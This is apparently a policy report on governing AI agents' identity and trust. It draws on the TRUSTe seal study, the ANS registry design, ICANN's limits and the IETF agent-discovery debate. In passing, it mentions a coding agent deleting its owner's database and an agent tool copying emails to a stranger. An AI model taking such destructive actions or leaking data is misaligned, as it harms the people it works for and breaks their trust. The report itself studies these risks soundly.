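Attestors could make their statements easier to check by making them narrower. "This agent is reliable" is hard for a critic to test. A signed report could give the version tested, the date, the tasks and the results, and the attestor could enter it in a public log. A customer might then discover that the report was dated before the release of the version it described, or that two unrelated agents had identical results. This would catch attestors that skipped the testing, but not those whose tests were too easy.

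### TRUSTe: a seal that bad sites were likelier to have

TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites, is a precedent for certifying conduct online. Websites paid up to $7,999 a year for a seal, which they displayed near their sign-up forms. Microsoft and eBay both had one. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether visitors were right to find the seal reassuring.

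A seal is evidence of good conduct only if good sites have it more often than bad ones:

P(seal | good) > P(seal | bad)

This is equivalent to saying that sites with the seal are good more often than sites without it, which is easier to measure. Edelman took about half a million of the most visited sites from a large American internet provider. He judged them using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software gave each site's forms a fresh email address and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the sites' programs on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

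| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without one | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without one | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Most sites with TRUSTe's seal were fine, but the seal was a reason to be slightly more suspicious of a site. The result held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and domain type, and also among sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

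The seal had become less reliable over time. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe certified in January 1998 later failed SiteAdvisor's tests, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 did. (These figures cover all members, not only those on the provider's list, which probably explains why the 2006 figure is below 5.4%.) Edelman suggests that visitors learn slowly, so the early members' good reputation kept attracting worse ones.

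TRUSTe relied heavily on applicants' descriptions of themselves. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It had revoked two seals in ten years.

BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, examined applicants more closely. Edelman credits it with some positive value, but the evidence is thin because it rests on three bad sites. The estimate reversed when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads, and neither result was statistically significant. The stricter seal also failed commercially, although its top fee was $1,000 lower than TRUSTe's. It had a backlog of applicants, had issued only 631 certificates and later closed to new applicants.

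### TRUSTe's reply and the regulator's case

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study. It said 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and every successful applicant had to make changes first. It also argued that SiteAdvisor tended to err towards calling sites untrustworthy. Of four bad members Edelman had named, TRUSTe said two had left the programme and a database error had put a third on its list.

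Edelman replied that one of the departed members had held its seal for at least 13 months and the other for at least eight, and that their practices had been bad all along. Some sites listed by mistake had stayed on the list for 17 months or more.

TRUSTe had a fair point about the measure. Its rules did not forbid members to send hundreds of emails a week, so a site could fail SiteAdvisor's test and still qualify for the seal under those rules. Edelman also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But visitors probably took the seal as a sign of general good conduct, and few would have known what the rules left out. An agent that reads "verified" in another agent's description could make the same mistake.

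In 2014 the FTC, the American consumer-protection regulator, alleged that between 2006 and January 2013 TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it advertised. TRUSTe settled for $200,000. It said the missed reviews were less than 10% of the total, according to *Seal Program TRUSTe Settles FTC Charges*, a summary by the law firm Winston & Strawn.

TRUSTe had promised to review sites every year, so the FTC could show that it had missed reviews without having to show that it had certified bad sites. A missed review is much easier to prove than an undeserved seal. But the penalty was small, at less than $200 per missed review, and it came almost two years after the last one. No browser maker could switch the seal off in the meantime.

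### What the ANS log adds

ANS models its log on Certificate Transparency. In the draft by Courtney and colleagues, the log records when an agent becomes active and when its registration is renewed or marked as outdated, expired or revoked. The log checks the registration authority's signature before accepting an entry. It does not record applications that an operator cancels before activation.

A website's certificate normally needs timestamps from at least two logs. In ANS, one company may run both the registration authority and the only log that records its work. According to the draft, ANS's guarantees fail if the operators of the registration authority and the log collude, and a single compromised operator "could forge events with no independent check".

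The main safeguard is to publish the log's top hash on a public ledger that neither operator controls. This would expose later attempts to rewrite or backdate entries, but a false registration would get a ledger timestamp just like a true one. The draft's second safeguard is to have one company register agents and another run the log. An independent log would make a false entry harder to hide, but it might still accept the entry because it checks who signed it, not whether the supplier asked for it.

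Suppose a corrupt authority arranges for a fraudster to get an identity certificate in the supplier's name. The fraudster would have trouble receiving calls at example.com, because the supplier still controls the domain's DNS records, but could make calls more easily. When the false agent contacts a customer, the draft's handshake has the customer check the certificate against the private CA, and the check succeeds. The supplier can publish its real certificate's fingerprint in a DNS record, which would reveal the fraud, but the customer's check doesn't include that record.

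The corrupt authority could also leave the certificate out of the log, so the supplier's monitor would find nothing. On the web, Chrome would reject an unlogged certificate. In ANS, each customer's operator would have to reject callers whose certificates aren't logged, and the draft doesn't require that.

Courtney and colleagues plan to let many registration authorities compete under a standards body like the CA/Browser Forum. Such a body would set common rules, but the Forum relies on browser makers to enforce its rules and doesn't remove bad CAs itself. The draft's nearest equivalent to the browser makers is whoever will decide which authorities' root keys go into the planned shared registry. That party could cut an authority off for most users at once, but the draft doesn't name it and leaves the stewardship of root keys to a later paper.

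The backers include both sellers and users of identity services, such as GoDaddy and Salesforce, so the project could in principle have each group check the other, as the Forum does. There is still time to decide whether to do this, because the software is at an early stage. CircleID reports that a Cloud Security Alliance review in June 2026 found mock cryptography, included for demonstration, in the reference version.

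Even a strict list of registration authorities would cover only identity. Someone else would have to decide which attestors to trust about an agent's conduct.

### Who could play the browser's part

A company would need to act for many customers at once, learn when attestors make mistakes, and not depend on their fees to discipline them as browser makers discipline CAs. Neither ANS nor NANDA puts anyone in this position, but several kinds of company meet some of these conditions.

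| Candidate | What it could withhold | Reason to be strict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Access to its models | Fraud by agents harms its reputation | Operators are its customers, and it can't cut off open-weight models |
| Agent platform | A listing, or a place in the default settings | Users may leave after bad experiences | It may favour its own agents and partners |
| Payment network | Payments to or from an agent | Disputes are costly for it and its member banks | It can't see leaks or bad advice |
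| Insurer | Cover, or a lower premium | It pays the claims | It needs loss records, and agents can operate uninsured |
| Scoring service | A good score | Customers can switch to a better service | Services may disagree, and somebody has to pay them |

The ANS draft includes only the scoring service, under the name Trust Index. Courtney and colleagues want many such services to compete so that no single source controls the result. This protects suppliers from an unfair scorer but weakens the threat to attestors, who lose little if one service out of fifty stops counting their reports. The source of a scorer's income also matters, because one that charged the agents it scored would be in TRUSTe's position.

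Model developers can quickly stop an agent that rents their model by cutting off its access. They may also see more of an agent's conduct than its customers do. But a developer that removed a popular attestor would cause problems for its own paying customers, and the operators it drove away could move to a competitor or an open-weight model.

An agent platform looks most like a browser, because most users keep its default settings. But a platform that also sells goods or agents has a motive to exclude attestors that approve its competitors. Google has less of this motive when it runs Chrome's root programme, because most of a CA's customers don't compete with Google.

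Insurers would pay for mistakes themselves, which neither TRUSTe nor BBBOnLine was willing to do. In its terms, TRUSTe told visitors not to rely on its seals. Edelman proposes making certifiers liable for their worst errors, but the liability would have to be large enough that skipping a test costs more than doing it. Suppose a proper test costs an attestor $3,000, and skipping it adds a 5% chance of approving an agent that goes on to cause a loss. If the attestor owes $50,000 for each such loss, skipping the test costs it $2,500 on average, which is less than the price of the test. If it owes $100,000, skipping costs $5,000 on average, and testing becomes the cheaper choice. An insurer that covered the attestor would have its own reason to check that the tests took place.

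Insurance has its own adverse-selection problem, because operators that know their agents are risky have the most reason to buy coverage. Insurers also need past claims to set premiums, and agents that deal with strangers are too new to have many.

For payments, the payment networks look like the strongest candidate to check attestors. Card networks already track how often customers dispute a merchant's charges. They could do the same for each attestor by pooling disputes across all the agents it approved, which would also help with the shortage of evidence. Suppose an attestor has approved 1,000 agents, certifying that each makes errors on at most one in 1,000 invoices, and each agent sends 1,000 invoices. If customers dispute every error, the network should see no more than about 1,000 disputes. Chance couldn't explain a total of 3,000, although three disputes about any one agent would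 prove little.

The network would have to allow for the fact that some customers dispute correct invoices and some attestors take on harder cases. It could then refuse to carry large payments for agents approved only by the worst attestors. It could also reject only those attestors' new approvals, as was done with Entrust, to give honest operators time to find another attestor.

If the main networks dropped an attestor, it would have few alternatives. Veditz answered the complaint about Mozilla's power by saying that users could choose another browser, but a supplier that needs card payments has less choice than a browser user.

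Payment networks also can't detect harm that doesn't lead to a disputed payment. When postmark-mcp copied companies' emails to a stranger, nobody had a charge to dispute. The company that hosts an agent might notice unusual outgoing messages, but the operator pays the host, so there would still be no independent check on anyone who vouches that the agent keeps data confidential.

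## What a central naming body should decide

ICANN's rules largely keep it from judging what people do with their domain names, so it offers little precedent for a naming body that also judges agents. The operator of a universal agent index might seem well placed to judge them because it would have an entry for every agent, whereas card networks and hosting companies each deal with only some.

### Names, search and conduct

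An index could do three jobs for the manufacturer's payment agent.

| Job | Example | If two providers give different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping names unique | Which agent is invoices.example.com? | Money may go to the wrong company |
| Search | Who sells brake pads? | The customer has two lists to compare |
| Judging conduct | Is this trader's agent safe to pay? | The customer follows the judge it trusts more |

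Two unconnected registries could each sell the name "brake-pads" to a different trader. A customer of one trader might then recommend brake-pads to another company, whose agent looks the name up in the other registry and finds the wrong trader. Complaints about one trader may also harm the other. Each registry's records are correct, so neither can solve the problem alone.

The DNS avoids such clashes by dividing the work. ICANN makes sure that only one registry runs .com. The registry makes sure that only one supplier holds example.com, and the supplier makes sure that only one of its agents uses invoices.example.com. The supplier could add a million agents under its domain without ICANN deciding anything. *AI Trust & Governance With DNS* (Williams, 2026) puts the number of endings such as .com at about 1,600, so the central list is short. Twelve organisations, including NASA and the University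 of Maryland, run the servers that publish it.

Uniqueness by itself doesn't even need a central body. If each agent used a random 256-bit key as its name, the chance that any two of a trillion agents had the same one would be about

(10¹²)² ÷ (2 × 2²⁵⁶) ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵⁴.

A central naming body is useful because people want short, familiar names, and several companies may want the same one. If names were derived from cryptographic keys instead, no clerk could recognise one on a contract, and a supplier that lost its key would lose its name too.

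The best search result depends on the buyer. One may want the cheapest brake pads and another the fastest delivery, and rival search services can serve both. Whether an agent's conduct is acceptable also depends on the customer, since a bank may reject an agent that a bakery would accept for a $20 order.

If only one company could read the full list of agents, its rivals couldn't build a search service, so a central body might have to decide who may copy the list. ICANN already requires the registries of generic top-level domains, such as .com, to share their lists of domains with approved applicants. Those lists include names like example.com but don't show which agents a supplier runs under them.

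### How ANS and NANDA divide the work

ANS takes its names from the DNS, so it doesn't need to decide who gets example.com. Its registration authority only records agents and leaves search and scoring to competing companies.

The publicity for ANS makes this division harder to see. 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service* (2026), a repost of the project's announcement, and CircleID both describe ANS as a standard for identity, verification and discovery. The standard does cover all three, but the registration authority does not. The division is useful because a company that both registered and ranked agents would have a reason to rank its own customers first.

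NANDA divides the work among registries. In *Beyond DNS*, Raskar and colleagues give several forms of name for different parts of the quilt:

- @agentx is an individual's or small business's agent, registered directly in the index.
- @japan:shop is a name tied to a place, much like a web address ending in .co.uk.
- @company leads to a company's agent store, and customers can reach the agents inside only through the store.
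- @company:shop is an agent in such a store that also appears in the index.
- @DID:company leads to a marketplace that uses decentralised identifiers, which don't depend on domain names.

The paper says NANDA "need not authenticate, authorize and govern all agents". Companies, industry groups or certification authorities would issue credentials within "trust zones", each covering one field. Two zones could sign each other's keys so a hospital's agent, for example, could accept a credential from an insurers' group. The index wouldn't do much searching either, because its records are too small to describe what an agent does. The paper's scorecard lists this as a drawback.

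NANDA is close to ANS on search and conduct but differs on names, because @japan and @company sit at the top of a new system outside the DNS. Somebody has to decide who may speak for Japan, and whether @delta belongs to the airline or the tap maker. Such decisions can take years. The retailer Amazon applied to ICANN for the ending .amazon in 2012. Brazil and Peru objected on behalf of the region with that name, and the ending entered the root only in 2020.

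### What ICANN may not regulate

ICANN's mission is to coordinate the names in the root, the registration policies for generic top-level domains, the top-level allocation of internet addresses, and some of the registries that internet protocols need. Section 1.1 of its *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2022) limits ICANN to that mission and bars it from imposing rules on "services that use the Internet's unique identifiers" or on their content, except where the mission expressly covers this.

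ICANN's bylaws bar it from regulating services that use the Internet's unique identifiers, such as domain names, outside the express scope of its mission. An agent that answers at invoices.example.com is such a service, so on a plain reading, ICANN couldn't require every agent with a domain name to pass a safety test.

According to ICANNWiki's *ICANN Bylaws*, these limits date from an October 2016 amendment, which also made clear that ICANN has no governmental regulatory authority. That same month, the United States government gave up its contract for overseeing the root. Supporters of the change wanted some assurance that ICANN wouldn't use its new independence to control what people publish.

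ICANN later had to decide whether it could enforce rules that a registry had volunteered to follow. A company that applies to run a new domain ending may promise extra restrictions, such as no adult material under an ending meant for children. If the promise is in the contract, ICANN may have to rule on whether a particular site breaks it. To avoid making such rulings itself, ICANN proposed to act only after an agreed outside auditor or monitor had found a breach.

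Domain Incite's *ICANN: We will NOT police content* reports that registries and registrars wanted ICANN to keep promises about content out of its contracts altogether and called any change to the bylaws a "slippery slope". Business groups, trademark owners and the committee that represents ordinary users disagreed, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN content policing power grab may be dead*. The trademark owners distinguished between rules that ICANN imposes and rules that a registry proposes for itself. ICANN decided against enforcing promises about content.

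An older paper, *Regulating Online Content through the Internet Architecture*, examines contract terms that ICANN added for new domain endings at governments' request, without its usual consensus process. The paper warns that if ICANN enforced these terms, private companies could end up policing content without having to consider the domain holder's freedom of expression.

The same issue could soon arise for agents. Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* (2026) discloses that its publisher is organising a bid to run the .agent top-level domain. If the winner promised to admit only agents that had passed an audit, it could apply that rule as its own policy, but customers shouldn't expect ICANN to make it keep the promise.

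### The exception for phishing and malware

Since April 2024, ICANN's standard contracts have required registrars and registries to act against "DNS abuse". The term covers phishing, malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), pharming (sending visitors to a false site by tampering with lookups) and spam that delivers any of these. A registrar with actionable evidence must promptly take reasonable steps to stop or disrupt the abuse, for example by suspending the domain.

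Registrars, not ICANN, examine complaints about individual websites, but ICANN can investigate whether a registrar responded properly. A registrar that persistently ignores complaints can lose its accreditation. ICANN may still have to look at the evidence to decide whether the registrar should have acted, so it can't completely avoid judging conduct. But the list of abuses it has to consider is short, and none of them is a matter of opinion.

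Most of the harm in this report's examples falls outside the list. Using a look-alike of the supplier's domain to trick the payment agent into revealing a banking password is phishing, but using it only to send a false invoice may count as ordinary fraud. A genuine supplier that bills for goods it never shipped is not committing DNS abuse, and neither is a coding agent that deletes its owner's database.

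The remedy also works poorly for agents that share a domain. The registrar can suspend example.com but can't switch off invoices.example.com alone, because the supplier controls the DNS records under its domain. Suspending the whole domain would take down the supplier's website and email too. In ANS, a registration authority can revoke a single agent's registration. A duty to act on abuse would therefore work better if it applied to registration authorities as well as registrars.

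### Disputes over names

The UDRP covers the general domain endings, but some country endings, such as .uk, have their own procedures. Its panels decide who has the right to a name, which is a narrower question than whether its holder behaves well. Williams of Infoblox, which sells DNS services, counts the UDRP among the reasons to reuse the DNS, but overstates its reach and powers by calling it an "accepted universal domain takedown process".

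To win, a trademark owner must prove that the domain is identical or confusingly similar to its mark, that the holder has no right or legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. The panel can then cancel the domain or transfer it to the trademark owner. It can't award damages or order anyone to return a payment.

If the supplier has a trademark, it could probably win example-invoices.com from an attacker who used that domain to imitate the supplier. The attacker's false invoices would count as evidence of bad faith. But a customer cheated by the supplier itself through example.com couldn't use the procedure, because nobody disputes the supplier's right to that domain.

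Agents often have names beneath a domain, which complicates disputes. A fraudster who owns parts-trader.com could call an agent delta-payments.parts-trader.com. A UDRP panel rules on the registered domain, and parts-trader.com doesn't infringe anyone's mark. If an index displayed only "delta-payments", it would mislead customers, and the UDRP wasn't built to correct that. Showing the full name would be simpler than creating a new kind of panel.

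### "An agent index needs its own ICANN"

Advocates of an ICANN for agents usually argue that ICANN keeps the web's names in order, that agents also need names, and that agents can do more damage than web pages. They conclude that a similar body should name agents and remove the dangerous ones.

The domain-name system already handles naming for agents that have domain names, so a new body is necessary only if an index creates new names, such as @delta. ICANN is not a precedent for giving that body the power to remove dangerous agents. A body that judged agents' behaviour would need general power over services, and ICANN's bylaws deny ICANN that power.

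Agents differ from websites in many ways, so this precedent doesn't prove the power would be wrong for them. But the reasons for withholding the power apply to agents too.

A supplier can't go elsewhere if a central naming body removes its name. Customers can still send a bank transfer if a card network drops the supplier by mistake, but if invoices.example.com stops working, every customer loses contact at once, including those who know the supplier well and think the decision is wrong.

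Losing a name also hurts honest companies more than fraudsters, because a fraudster can carry on under a new domain while an established company loses its reputation and contacts. If the old name disappears from the index, customers may also find it harder to look up past complaints.

A worldwide body would also have to choose among national laws. An agent that takes bets may be legal in one country and criminal in another. The body could remove it everywhere or nowhere, and governments on both sides would press it to change its decision. Competing services could follow different laws in different places.

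A central body can spread a warning about a dangerous agent quickly without deleting the agent's name. Speed matters because some agents are dangerous to everyone, and fifty scoring services may take too long to reach the same conclusion. Browser makers protect the web from bad CAs because a few of them can act for nearly all users. A central naming body could, for example, publish a signed notice that an agent's key is stolen, and each customer's payment agent could hold payments while its owner checked. A mistaken notice would still cost an honest supplier some business, but customers who knew it was wrong could ignore it.

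A central naming body could reasonably decide the following:

- who holds each name at its own level, and what happens when a name lapses or two parties claim it
- what checks a registry must make before it lists an agent, and what it must record
- who may copy the list of names, so that search services can compete
- how quickly a registry must respond to evidence of a short list of abuses, such as impersonation or a stolen key.

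The naming body should let others judge whether an agent writes accurate invoices, keeps secrets or gives good tax advice. Combining these judgments with naming in one index might look simpler to a customer, but an honest mistake about an agent's conduct would then make the index wrong about which agents exist.

### The IETF debate on finding agents

Engineers have had a similar argument about search. The IETF's *DAWN problem statement* (May 2026) described how software finds agents through proprietary directories or addresses entered by hand, so agents from different organisations can't easily work together. Many engineers wanted to change this, and at a meeting in Vienna on 21 July they discussed whether to set up a working group, DAWN, to standardise discovery.

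According to the IETF's session notes (2026), Jonathan Rosenberg wanted the group to exclude internet-wide discovery because he thought it was unsolvable. He thought discovery inside one company was manageable using directories like those that already list staff accounts. Eric Rescorla agreed that the two were entirely different problems and said discovery at internet scale was "not plausible". He also thought it was far too early to ask whether to use the DNS.

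Rescorla asked what would happen if an agent searched the whole internet for someone to translate French into English. Thousands of agents could truthfully offer to do it, and others could lie. Stephen Farrell similarly doubted that the DNS could handle a search for an MRI scan. The DNS can return the record for a name the caller already has, but it cannot rank a thousand offers.

Toerless Eckert suggested that complex questions would need a large database with an AI system in front of it, since no discovery protocol he knew of could answer them. That is more or less a search engine. The web has no standard protocol for finding a good translator either. Instead, Google and its rivals copy pages, and each ranks them in its own way. The objections from Rosenberg and Rescorla are therefore good reasons not to standardise internet-wide search, but they don't rule out companies offering it.

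Raskar said that when an agent's identity isn't tied to a domain, one party may maintain the identity, another the agent's description and a third the running software. He asked the group whether a hybrid might support that split, with or without the DNS, but didn't present a design. Steven Mih asked the group to include operators who have no domain.

Usama Sardar said it made little sense for the plan to exclude trust, because software searching for agents at internet scale would find some malicious ones. Jari Arkko proposed the smaller task of finding something through a party that the caller already knows and trusts. Éric Vyncke, the director responsible for the session, also wanted a narrow scope so that the group could finish its work.

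*AI, IPv6, and the future Internet at IETF 126* (2026), an attendee's account on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry, reports enough support to continue. It adds that the group could use the DNS to carry requests without storing complicated agent descriptions in it.

The dispute about scope continued in August, when members of the IETF steering group voted on a draft charter that covered discovery within a local network, within an organisation and between organisations. Roman Danyliw blocked it, asking how "between organizations" differed from the internet.

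The charter that the IETF approved in October addresses his point by limiting discovery over the public internet to "cooperating parties with trust relationships". Its example is a customer or member of example.org who wants to find all of example.org's agents. DNS-AID, a proposal that Williams describes, already does something similar with the DNS. A company lists its agents at a fixed name under its own domain, such as index._agents.example.com.

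Under the charter, the group will also protect the information from tampering; under the August draft, it would only have considered doing so. Its scope excludes searching the wider internet, ranking agents, cataloguing what they can do, managing their identities and evaluating whether to trust them.

The IETF thinks it can standardise how a customer finds the agents of a company it already knows, largely with existing protocols. That would be enough for the supplier's existing customers to find the invoicing agent, but it wouldn't help the manufacturer discover a new trader in spare parts.

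The exclusions settle much less, because they apply to the group's "initial phase" and a later charter may take up any of them. The IETF has kept trust evaluation from delaying simpler work, without deciding that competing services should do it or that a central body never should.

The approved group was weeks old when the IETF met in San Francisco in November. CircleID's *IETF 127*, a round-up of DNS topics at that meeting, covers quantum-resistant signatures and private network names, but its summary does not mention agent discovery. That is weak evidence either way, since DAWN isn't limited to the DNS.

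### What the domain industry stands to gain

Most of the companies that want to build agent names on domains sell something that depends on domains. GoDaddy, where ANS began, is a registrar. Identity Digital, where DNSid began, had more than 34 million domains by its own count, according to Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*. Verisign, which runs .com, has proposed two new types of DNS record, one that describes how to connect to an agent and one that lists the domains where such records are. *Proposed New DNS Resource Record Types for AI Agent Discovery*, a CircleID article by four of the people who wrote the Verisign proposal, praises domain names as "unique, stable, neutral" identifiers.

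How much these companies gain depends on the design. Suppose the world has 100 million agents that deal with strangers. If each needed its own domain at $10 a year, their operators would pay $1 billion a year. The operators would pay no extra domain fees if all the agents used names beneath domains the operators already had. ANS and DNS-AID work with such names. DNSid's preference for a separate domain for each agent therefore deserves closer scrutiny than the general case for using the DNS.

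Domain companies could also earn money in other ways, such as charging for registration in an index. ICANN isn't a neutral judge either, because its income comes mainly from fees on domains. A body that benefits from each new name shouldn't decide alone how many names an agent needs.

The case for reusing the DNS can rest on suppliers' ability to switch providers rather than on anyone's good faith. Suppliers can move their domains between hosting companies, and control of the DNS is spread across many registries and registrars. A supplier that dislikes one registry or registrar can usually choose another, although leaving .com for another ending means changing its name.

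Domain Brief describes Groundmark, a proposal that uses the DNS without a central registry for agents. An agent signs its requests, and its operator publishes the key in a DNS record. A separate identity service confirms who the operator is and must disclose how it checked. Elliot Noss, a former head of the registrar Tucows, is behind the project, so it too comes from the domain business. But its design lets identity services compete, and customers can compare their methods.

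### The alternative of private agent stores

Like Sine, Williams warns that private platforms may take over if organisations can't publish their own agents. Williams is particularly worried about paid placement, where a less reputable agent buys a higher position in the results.

People from outside the domain industry joined registrars in identifying some of the same risks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Who controls whether your AI agents can be found* reports on a roundtable of 25 senior people from cloud providers, domain registrars, governments and standards bodies. They found that platforms limit discovery to agents in their own systems, that no single registry is comprehensive, and that registries can lock in their customers. Where telephone and network companies build discovery into their networks, control may pass to those companies, and in some cases to a state.

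Private stores can also do things that a neutral naming body shouldn't. A store can test agents before listing them, refund customers, and expel an agent whose conduct is legal but unpleasant. It can expel an agent quickly because expulsion doesn't remove it from the rest of the internet. Customers who want a cautious selection may be better off using a store than an open search.

Suppliers are at risk when a store also owns their agents' names. Suppose a supplier's agent is known only by its store name, @platform:supplier. If the store raises its commission, the supplier can leave, but its customers' contracts and payment lists will still use the old name, and its reviews will stay behind. If the agent is instead named invoices.example.com and listed in three stores, the supplier can leave one and lose only the customers who rely on that store.

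NANDA's quilt doesn't automatically prevent this. Its @company form lets a store be the only way to reach the agents inside, and even @company:shop starts with the store's name. The index would make those agents easier to find but leave the store in control of what they are called. Requiring stores to accept and display a name the supplier already owns would do more for competition than another central registry.
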